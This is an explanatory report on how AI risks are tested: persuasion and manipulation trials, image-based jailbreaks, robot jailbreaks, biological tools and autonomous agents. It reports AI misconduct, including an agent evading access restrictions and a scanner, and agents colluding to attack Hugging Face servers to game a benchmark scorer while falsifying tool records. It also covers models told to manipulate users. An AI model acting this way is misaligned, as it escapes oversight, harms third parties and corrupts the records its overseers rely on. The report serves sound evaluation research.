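The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p. Canvassers usually speak to people rather than type, so the experiment may understate their skill.

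These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their agreement again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A shift of 1.9 points is still notable after one short chat, but measuring only the immediate effect would overstate the lasting change nearly sevenfold.

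### Google DeepMind's trials of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a riskier one, discussed the choice with the model, and then divided the money again. They could then stake a small bonus on their decision. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

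About a third of participants in each domain talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read information cards that favoured one side.

The model had its strongest effect in finance and its weakest in health. In health, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reassuring result from one subject or country is therefore weak evidence about another.

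The researchers also used an AI judge to look for the eight tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. But the extra manipulation did not change more people's minds on public policy, and it helped on only some measures in finance and health.

Some tactics may have backfired. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with more. The researchers did not adjust these correlations for the number they tested. A model might also appeal to guilt once a person is already resisting, so guilt could be correlated with failure without causing it.

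The cards complicate the headline comparison because they already argue for one side. They also differ from the model in two ways, since they are static and contain no tailored replies. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 40% of people changed their minds after a chat, 25% after reading cards and 10% after neither, the odds ratio for the chat would be 2 against the cards and 6 against doing nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat as their control, so comparing the two sets of results can't show that one model is more persuasive than another.

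Comparing the two versions of the model isolates manipulation better, since both chat, but it is still imperfect because the version without manipulative instructions also used some of the tactics.

### Whether a model will try

The count of tactics is a measure of propensity, and testers can measure propensity without recruiting participants. Akbulut and colleagues describe several existing benchmarks that do this. PersuSafety tests whether a model rejects unethical persuasion tasks, and DarkBench tests for habits such as flattery and trying to keep a user talking. Concordia also looked at propensity and found that DeepSeek's model avoided persuasion on harmful topics less often than competing models did.

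Developers can easily repeat such tests on every release. The tests can also detect the companion chatbot's appeal to guilt, which an opinion survey would miss. However, a model that refuses to write propaganda on request may still manipulate in ordinary conversation, as Gemini 3 Pro did in some replies without being told to.

When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated participants, the model used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently from people. A developer relying on simulated users could therefore misestimate how often its model uses these tactics with people, even if the judge identifying the tactics made no mistakes.

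### One model persuading another

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory also had models try to persuade other models. They tested ten recent models as persuaders. In one experiment, each persuader tried to reverse the attitude of a model playing a voter, and in another it tried to manipulate how a model voted.

The models usually succeeded at persuasion in both experiments. In the attitude experiment, success rates ran from 82.2% for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Any movement in the intended direction counted as success, so these high rates don't necessarily mean that attitudes changed much. In the voting experiment, rates ran from 65.3% for GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for Doubao, which had ranked last in the attitude experiment. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between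 the two success rates is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean an identical order. Because two simulations by the same laboratory ranked the models so differently, neither ranking reliably shows which model is most persuasive in general.

The score also depends heavily on the model that plays the target. Liu and colleagues think current models are easily persuaded because developers train them to please users. To test a remedy, they trained two Qwen models on 9,566 records of how people with different personalities respond to persuasion. Against the same persuaders, the training reduced the average shift in opinion by about 60% in the smaller model and 49% in the larger one.

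An earlier edition of the Shanghai report included an experiment with people, in which more capable models were generally more persuasive. The new voting experiment didn't show this pattern. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in the voting experiment and the smallest average shift in the attitude experiment. This may reflect a reluctance to manipulate rather than a lack of skill, but the scores can't distinguish between the two.

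### How far the designs agree

A human trial measures how much people change, a propensity test measures what a model attempts, and a simulation measures how one model responds to another. Google DeepMind's trials are the best evidence that these measures can diverge, because the same model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in one condition as in another but usually had much the same effect on people.

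Even the human trials measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI the strategy that earlier research had found most effective, so they measured something close to its full persuasive ability, but they did not separate honest from manipulative influence. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two but did not compare the model with human persuaders. They also studied the model only as the manipulator in a conversation, while Google DeepMind's threshold covers misuse more broadly, which could include using a model to write material for a propaganda campaign.

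Simulations are appealing because they cost little to run. To justify using them in place of human trials, a developer would first have to show that both methods rank models in the same order. Simulations are more useful for testing whether one AI agent can persuade another, because the target in that case really is a model.

### Relationships, tailoring and rival messages

All these experiments used text, and most involved a single short conversation between strangers. A long relationship could make a model more or less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think their AI's advantage over human persuaders may not hold against people whom the listener already knows and trusts. A companion chatbot might gain some of that trust. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they have yet to study.

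Fading matters less when conversations are frequent. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 5 points and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The effect then approaches 5/(1 − r), which is just below 6 points if 15% survives and 25 points if 80% survives. The ten-month follow-up doesn't measure how much would survive a day or a week, and real effects may not add up this way. A trial that varied the number of conversations and the gaps between them would help to show how the effects accumulate.

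Researchers also disagree about how much personalisation adds to persuasion. According to Akbulut and colleagues, one study from 2024 found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another from 2025 found only small effects. The studies defined personalisation differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A chatbot that remembers a year of private conversations would have far more information about a user than a questionnaire can collect, including when the user is lonely or short of money. That information would be hard to recreate in an experiment and unethical to exploit.

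To estimate effects across a population, testers also need to know how many people a model reaches. Suppose 2% of an electorate chooses to talk to a campaign's chatbot, which raises their agreement by 13 points. Average agreement across the electorate then rises by 0.26 points. A general assistant used by half the electorate could match that by moving its users about half a point, and no campaign would have to attract them. An effect that small would be difficult to detect in a trial of a few thousand people.

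In these trials, people heard from one persuader at a time. In an election they would also hear from opponents, friends and journalists, and some of the effects would cancel out. But equal access to AI wouldn't necessarily make the contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Testers could learn something about competing persuasion by having two chatbots argue opposite sides with the same person.

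### Whether persuasion fits a threshold

The trials have greatly weakened the claim that persuasion is too vague to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's lead over elite debaters at 3.1 to 6.1 points (95% confidence interval). They also had a natural benchmark in the best human persuaders they could recruit.

A better objection is that human studies are slow and expensive. Their experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and a developer may release several models in that time. Google DeepMind has published human results alongside a release, but recruiting thousands of people for every model is difficult, and the cheaper designs are not yet reliable substitutes.

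OpenAI's objection about severity is harder to answer. These experiments changed opinions about policy and moved pennies to a charity. They don't show how persuasion could lead to harm on the scale OpenAI's criteria require, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for votes or large donations. It is plausible that small harms add up, but the trials don't provide the evidence about reach and lasting effects needed to support that argument.

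OpenAI's preference for society-wide remedies is less convincing. Provenance records can help people spot a faked photograph, but a person talking to ChatGPT already knows the words come from an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

A capability threshold also needs a sensible response once a model crosses it. If OpenAI had set the threshold at "more persuasive than professionals", current models would probably have crossed it, at least in text. For biological weapons, the company can block dangerous topics, but a persuasive model seems to succeed largely by supplying relevant information quickly, which is also why people use it. In the trial, making the model wait a minute and a half before each short reply removed its advantage, but few customers would accept that delay.

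I think a threshold for propensity would work better. A developer could promise to hold back a model that manipulates users in more than a set share of replies when nobody has told it to, or that makes more false claims when it argues for one side. Training can change both behaviors, and the developer wouldn't have to prove that each manipulative reply succeeded. This threshold would cover the companion chatbot and the false figure about the bus lane.

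It would not address a chatbot that gives accurate information but poses as a neutral adviser. That problem comes from a customer's instructions, which testers can't see before release. OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes more sense in that case, provided the monitoring checks for hidden sponsors as well as false claims.

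## Images, audio, video, robots and biological models

People now give AI models photographs and recordings as well as text, and get back pictures, speech and video. Most tests for severe risk still use text, as the persuasion trials did. Other modalities can carry a harmful request past safeguards built for text, be the harmful output themselves, or give a model an ability that text tests don't show.

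### Requests, outputs and abilities

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) showed in *FigStep* that putting a prohibited request into an image can get it past a model's safeguards. Six open-weight models that could read images complied with such requests 82.5% of the time on average. The models had learned to refuse typed requests, but evidently not the same words shown in an image.

Those models are long out of date, and the gap can be avoided. OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound in one network. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe answers to 93% of spoken requests and 95% of written ones.

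A sexualised picture of a real person is harmful even without harmful text. xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced such pictures on a huge scale in early 2026. Making them takes no dangerous knowledge, so testing Grok for such knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work from images, an ability that text tests miss. A novice who follows a written protocol may be unable to describe what went wrong, but can photograph it. The institute's questions combined text with images and covered problems such as contamination or an equipment reading that a novice might misinterpret. For a long time the models' answers were far worse than a PhD student's advice, but in mid-2025 models beat the experts for the first time. The experts scored only 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks, so a model could beat them and still often be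 wrong.

### How developers apply severe-risk frameworks to generators

OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply their safety frameworks unevenly to image, voice and video products. The table compares four of these products with two language models. It draws on OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) and *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), as published in May.

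| Product | Kind of model | Result under the company's framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Language | Treated as High for cyber and for biology and chemistry |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Image | Tested for cyber and biology, below High in both |
| GPT-Live-1 | Voice | Judged below High when working alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language | Tested, reached no critical capability level |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Image | Inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
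| Gemini Omni Flash | Video | No result given |

Both companies have since published newer cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes one for ChatGPT Images 2.6, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* include one for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

OpenAI used to infer the risks of image generation from earlier tests too. When it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it ran no severe-risk tests beyond those it had originally run on GPT-4o, although it recognised that the model's ability to draw instructional diagrams brought a new kind of risk (OpenAI, 2025).

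A year later, OpenAI tested that risk directly in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Testers wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), a bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the results accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI then gave the image generator the protections it would give a model rated High in biology, including a safety policy written specifically for images.

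In September 2026, OpenAI tested Images 2.5 using biology and cyber tests designed for language models. It prompted the generator to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither version of the generator reached OpenAI's High capability threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological protections anyway. It didn't publish the scores.

This method allows a generator to be compared with a language model, but it is an odd way to use a generator. A generator might fail the test because it garbles small lettering, and someone who wanted its help with a weapon would probably ask for a clear diagram instead. The expert's review of infographics in April was closer to the actual danger, but OpenAI reported no such review for the newer model.

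Google DeepMind reasoned more simply that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was unlikely to reach any critical capability level, because the company's most capable general model had reached none and the image model was likely to perform similarly. This is a reasonable argument about what the model knows, but it leaves out what a good diagram adds.

Google did measure the quality of the model's diagrams, but only as a selling point. For factual accuracy in infographics, the new model scored 1,114 when it could search the web, against 881 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. If these are standard Elo ratings, the new model would win about 79% of direct comparisons. It may also draw more accurate infographics for people with bad intentions, which is a reason to include this ability in the safety assessment.

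### Testing pictures for prohibited content

Most published results for image generators concern ordinary content rules, such as those on sexual or violent pictures. OpenAI tests the whole system with prompts designed to produce a prohibited image, and measures how often such an image would reach the user. For the main version of Images 2.5, the rate was 1.09%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The rate for sexual content fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, while the rate for help with wrongdoing rose from 2.45% to 2.86%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

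OpenAI reported a rate of about 0.9% for Images 2.0 in April and 1.64% for the same product in September. Presumably the prompts or the grading changed, as they often do between OpenAI's system cards.

The overall rate can also hide how much the model and the filters each prevent. Images 2.0 has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws. In standard mode, it made prohibited pictures in 22.0% of attempts, and the filters caught 96.1% of those pictures. In thinking mode, it made them in 6.7% of attempts, and the filters caught 87.5%. Prohibited pictures therefore got through in almost the same share of attempts in both modes. The filters may have done worse in thinking mode because the pictures it still produced were harder to recognise as prohibited. Even so, an attacker who got the model to make a prohibited picture would have a better chance of getting it past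 the filters than the overall rate suggests.

### Video

Google once published slightly more about severe risks from video generators. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* rates the risks of self-replication, tool use, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons as low. For Gemini Omni Flash, a later model that makes video with sound from text, images, audio or other video, Google described its content-safety testing but gave no results and no assessment against its capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite Model Card* refers readers to the Veo 3 card and reports no safety regression from Veo 3.1.

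A video generator is very unlikely to copy itself to another computer, so its risk report can omit self-replication tests with little loss. Omitting impersonation is more serious. Omni Flash can change what a person in a video says, and Google restricted this feature while it studied how to release it responsibly. That was sensible, but Google didn't name a test the feature had to pass before release, so outsiders can't judge whether a later release is justified. Google DeepMind's framework already has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it could use to assess videos that falsely show real people saying things.

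### Voice, from GPT-4o to GPT-Live

In 2024, OpenAI ran most of its severe-risk tests of GPT-4o on text, but it tested persuasion in both text and audio and rated each separately. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) recounts that OpenAI compared the model's persuasiveness with that of articles, audio clips and conversations by humans, and measured the effects immediately and again after a week. Using thresholds set in advance, OpenAI rated voice a low risk and text "marginally" a medium one.

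At the time, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, so this marginal result made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. Samadi points out that people may repeat the word "medium" more readily than the qualification. A reader who saw only the overall rating could easily have assumed the new voice feature was responsible, but OpenAI had concluded that voice did not meaningfully increase severe risks.

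The result is evidence that a more vivid modality is not always more persuasive. But voice can cause problems unrelated to persuasion. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly began imitating the user's voice. A transcript would not have shown this, so OpenAI built a classifier to detect unapproved voices, and it caught every meaningful deviation in the company's tests. OpenAI scored most other audio tests from transcripts. It also warned that its synthetic test speech might not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

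OpenAI built new tests for GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, using recordings that users had agreed to share. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 out of 1 for safety on requests about illicit behaviour, up from 0.74 for the previous voice model. The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old one handled badly.

The result on emotional reliance is more worrying given this advantage. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 against the old model's 0.88, although the difference was not statistically significant. On artificial prompts written to target difficult cases, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep trying to steer the model. Emotional reliance would develop under these conditions, so the recordings are probably the better guide.

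OpenAI did not test GPT-Live for AI self-improvement, because the model is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier language model. OpenAI judged that GPT-Live could not plausibly reach the High level in any tracked category when working alone. But the version customers use can pass difficult work to OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI says that those models' safeguards apply to this work and that it also monitors the calls. A voice model might still leave out a worrying detail when it passes on a request, so testers would need to check the two models together.

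### The Grok image episode

In late December 2025, the social network X, which belongs to xAI, began letting users edit posted pictures with Grok. Many used the feature to undress women in photographs or put them in revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times, using a different method, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

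The centre extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. It didn't separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, so its estimate is not a count of victims. Still, the two analyses leave little doubt that Grok produced an enormous number of these images.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own later that month. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

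xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It set some numerical limits. For example, Grok was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on dangerous subjects, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. There was no limit for sexual images. xAI's usage rules did prohibit pornographic depictions of real people, but Grok could have met every numerical limit in the framework while breaking those rules millions of times.

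The company could have tested for this, as OpenAI did with its own image generators. But even a generator that did well on the tests could produce many sexual images if people tried often enough. If 0.5% of a million requests succeeded, it would produce 5,000. As with emotional dependence, the harm adds up across many separate cases.

### What robot safety tests measure

Engineers have long tested how hard a robot arm presses and whether it stops when someone steps into its path. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language also has to recognise that some harmless-looking actions are dangerous. Putting a plastic bowl on a hot stove could start a fire, even if the robot stays within its force and speed limits.

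In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used hospital injury reports and real scenes to write questions about which actions a robot should avoid. The best combination of a model and a set of written rules gave the desired answer 84.3% of the time.

This score measures whether a model recognises a hazard it is shown. It doesn't show whether a robot would notice the same hazard in a cluttered kitchen, or stop in time. Trials with real robots can show that, but it takes many trials without an injury to establish that the injury rate is low. If a robot completes 300 independent tasks without hurting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per task, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot doing 50 tasks a day would injure someone every two days on average.

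People can also deliberately make robots cause harm. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) attacked three robotic systems run by language models, one of which used GPT-4o to plan its actions, and got all three to accept harmful physical tasks. Tests of whether a language model refuses harmful requests cover only part of this danger, because an instruction such as "Move forward two metres" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the robot's surroundings.

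Neither OpenAI's tracked categories nor Google DeepMind's capability levels include injuries caused by robots. The omission fits frameworks about severe harm, since one robot is unlikely to hurt thousands of people. But a fault in a model that controls many thousands of robots could hurt that many.

### Biological sequence models

A biological sequence model learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. It can propose new sequences or predict how changing a sequence would affect the molecule. Scientists use these models to design medicines and enzymes, but the same abilities might help someone modify a toxin or a pathogen.

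Readers can learn little about biological sequence models from a report on a chatbot. Chatbot testers check whether the model gives useful explanations and whether it refuses harmful requests. A sequence model usually does neither; it outputs a string of letters, and testers may need laboratory work to find out whether that sequence does what the designer intended.

Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that chatbots mainly make existing methods accessible to more people, while biological design tools could raise the limit of what experts can do. A trial with novices, the usual way to measure a chatbot's uplift, would therefore be a poor test of a design tool. Testers would have to compare skilled scientists with and without the tool on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

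Chatbots are also learning to use biological software. The UK AI Security Institute gave models web search and bioinformatics tools and asked them to design plasmids, small loops of DNA used in genetic engineering. By 2025, the models could find the needed sequences online when given only general instructions, but they struggled to complete a design. Testing the models without these tools would not have shown either result.

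According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts, only 3% of 375 surveyed biological tools had any safeguards. Many biological tools may be too harmless to need them, though. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, is more informative because it also rates how dangerous the tools are. It placed 13 of the 57 tools it assessed in the highest-risk group, and 8 of those 13 were fully open.

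Developers of open tools can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, so they often try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Black and colleagues (2025) showed in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that further training on viral sequences could restore some of the missing ability. Excluding the data makes misuse harder, but a test of the original model can't show how capable an altered copy would be.

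### When text tests are enough

One could argue that developers need only test text, because any catastrophic plan depends on language. An attacker has to choose a target, obtain materials and solve problems, and a model that can't reason about these steps in text is unlikely to do better in pictures or speech. Text tests are also cheaper, so a developer can run more of them.

The argument works well for cyberattacks and automated AI research, where the work is mostly code and other text. It also holds to some extent for knowledge of biological weapons, because an image generator can hardly draw an accurate diagram of a process that neither it nor the language model behind it has learned.

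A text test of what a model knows doesn't show whether its safeguards work on pictures. A filter that blocks written instructions may miss the same instructions in a diagram. OpenAI tested its image monitor for Images 2.0 on 772 pictures in the biological risk category. It reported that the monitor performed comparably to its text-based protections but did not publish the rates.

Text tests are not enough when language isn't the difficult part of a task. A novice may understand every word of a protocol and still need help interpreting what they see in a petri dish. A robot can describe a safe plan correctly and still drop a pan while carrying it out. Making sexualised images or imitating voices requires almost no planning, so text tests reveal very little about these risks.

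The evidence on persuasion is mixed. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a higher risk in text than in voice, but the test measured short-term influence on opinions, not whether people become more attached to a companion they can talk to aloud.

Developers can check whether text tests are a good substitute for tests in another modality by running the same test in both, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's refusals. If the results agree closely, developers could rely mainly on text for that harm and repeat the comparison when they change the model or its filters.

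## Autonomous agents and groups of agents

A test of a model in a chat window reveals little about what the same model will do as an agent. The parameters stay the same, but the agent has tools that let it act, permissions that determine which actions need approval, and often a memory that carries information from one session to the next, and it may work for days. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, connects these parts, so two companies can use the same model to build agents that pose quite different dangers.

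The length of a test can by itself change the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It instead followed the benchmark's own rules, which called for a public submission on GitHub, and spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up. If the test had stopped after forty minutes, this model would also have appeared contained.

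Long runs also give testers a reason to score an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it, it kept trying and openly told the user that it was working around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A tester who scores single actions would miss this. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which short tests can't show.

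### One model in four set-ups

Suppose a hotel chain buys access to one model. The chain first uses the model to answer guests' questions in a chat window. It then uses the model as a coding agent to repair the booking software and as a browser agent to order supplies from websites. Finally, the chain runs several copies as a group, with one agent planning the work and the others carrying it out.

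| Set-up | What the model gains | What carries over from earlier tests | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Conversation only | Nothing, as this is the starting point | Knowledge, advice and refusals |
| Coding agent | Files, a command line, hours of running time | Dangerous knowledge found in chat | Skills that seemed absent in chat, and damage done during innocent tasks |
| Browser agent | Websites, accounts, a payment card | Most planning and coding skill | Obedience to instructions planted in web pages, and unapproved purchases or messages |
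| Group | Messages from other agents, and their combined permissions | What each agent can do alone | Collusion, spreading errors, and what the agents can do together |

As with other capability tests, a model's successes in chat are a better guide to what it can do as a coding agent than its failures are. The agent may solve a problem that the model failed to solve in chat, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

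Refusal rates are a poor guide to the risk from agents, since an agent can do harm that nobody requested. For example, a hotel's coding agent might delete a table of bookings because doing so makes a failing test pass. The agent would have had no harmful request to refuse, because no guest or employee made one.

Permissions can also combine in ways that tests of single agents miss. Suppose one agent can read payroll files but can't send email, while another can email anyone but can't open the files. Neither can leak the payroll alone, but they can do it together if they can message each other.

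### What current reports measure

Current system cards and outside reports mainly test how long a task an agent can complete alone, how much AI research it can automate, whether it resists malicious instructions in material it reads, whether it takes harmful actions in simulated workplaces, and whether it cheats.

METR measures autonomous agents by their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. It also stated that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testers need enough tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time, and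 the strongest models now fail too few. METR's tasks can therefore no longer support a claim that one of these models has a time horizon below some dangerous length, unless that length is well under 16 hours.

A 50% success rate also suits some decisions better than others. An attacker who can retry a break-in may only need an agent that succeeds one time in ten, but a hotel that uses an agent to pay its staff needs it to succeed nearly every time.

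Tests of research automation have the same ceiling problem, as do some tests of whether agents resist malicious instructions in web pages and documents. A perfect score on a fixed set of planted instructions is only modest evidence of safety, because an attacker can write new ones.

Simulated workplaces, such as those Lynch and colleagues built, let testers observe actions that would be unacceptable in a real office, though an agent that recognises the simulation may act differently. Cheating is easier to study because agents do it on ordinary tasks, where Gray Swan found that rates vary widely among recent models. Cheating inflates a capability score, and it may also require a skill that the test wasn't measuring.

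### What the AI Agent Index found

Most companies that sell agents publish none of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents for 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23.

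Browser agents are a particular concern because they and deployed business agents had the most autonomy. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that works without further approval once a user gives it a task. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Security researchers had documented that two of the five browser agents were vulnerable to planted instructions.

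In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer gives a good explanation for the gap. He says many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little about the agent built on top, although the agent's planning, tools and memory produce much of the behaviour that matters for safety.

The index measures disclosure, so a developer with no published results may still have run tests. The researchers asked every company to check its entry, but only four gave substantive comments. They ran no experiments of their own, and the counts are nearly a year old. The index excludes agents that companies use only internally, and the most serious agent incident of 2026 mainly involved an agent of that kind.

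### Products built on another company's model

Apart from the big AI companies and Chinese developers, nearly everyone in the index builds on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This divides the knowledge a tester needs among different companies. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and can read its internal activations, but may not know which tools a customer has connected. The company that builds the product knows the tools but can't inspect the model. The business that uses the agent sets its permissions and often knows the least about the model or the tools.

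HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up agents by filling in templates, shows how responsibility gets divided. It uses only OpenAI models and selects them automatically. Actions require approval by default, but agents triggered automatically, such as by a database change, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues note that a security firm tested Breeze, but they found no published methods or results.

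The product's builder is usually best placed to test it, because the builder can run the whole agent and change it before customers get it. But the builder can't test every version. A platform with 5 models and 20 optional tools allows 5 × 2²⁰ combinations, or about 5.2 million, not counting permission settings. The builder would have to concentrate on the most dangerous versions, such as agents that can both read private files and send messages outside the company.

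The model's developer could make the builder's testing much easier by sharing known failures and announcing model updates in advance, since an update can invalidate the builder's results. Independent testers can buy a finished product and attack it as a customer would, without the model developer's help. But they can't see the hidden parts of the scaffold or know how other customers have configured the product.

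### How groups can fail

Groups of agents can collude, spread failures from one agent to another, or start coordinating without anyone having planned it.

Collusion means that agents cooperate to defeat a rule or a check. Suppose one agent writes code with a serious flaw in 10% of its changes, and a second agent reviews them. If the reviewer misses one flaw in ten, regardless of which flaws the writer tends to make, 1% of changes get through with a flaw. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer and misses half of its flaws, 5% get through with one. Copies may share blind spots without colluding, so a high miss rate doesn't establish collusion. Testers would need to read the agents' messages and reasoning to tell collusion from shared blind spots.

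Failures spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. The output might contain a mistake or an instruction that an attacker planted. This can happen between agents from different companies. After OpenAI's model posted its results on GitHub, OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating at the time. In this case a useful technique spread, but a hidden flaw could have spread the same way.

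Unplanned coordination is the hardest to test for, because the developer doesn't think it is running a group. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a weakness in its restrictions. If testers run 20 agents separately, they have a 2% chance of seeing one find it. If 1,200 agents run at once, the chance that at least one finds the weakness is about 70%, assuming independence. If that agent can tell the others, all 1,200 can use it.

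### The Hugging Face incident

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep each agent isolated. Each one had to break into a program using one specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into this way, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

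METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and the agents gained control of some of its servers. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could trick it, rather than to steal answers.

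About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers for the evaluation.

Several of METR's findings would not have appeared in tests of single agents. One agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board during its active periods. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances on the benchmark to get information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

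Agents also falsified records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case that METR noticed was a small and obvious test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. That is somewhat reassuring about intent, but falsified records make the transcripts less reliable for investigators whatever the motive.

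The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies from these agents but isn't confident it would have detected any. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where noted.

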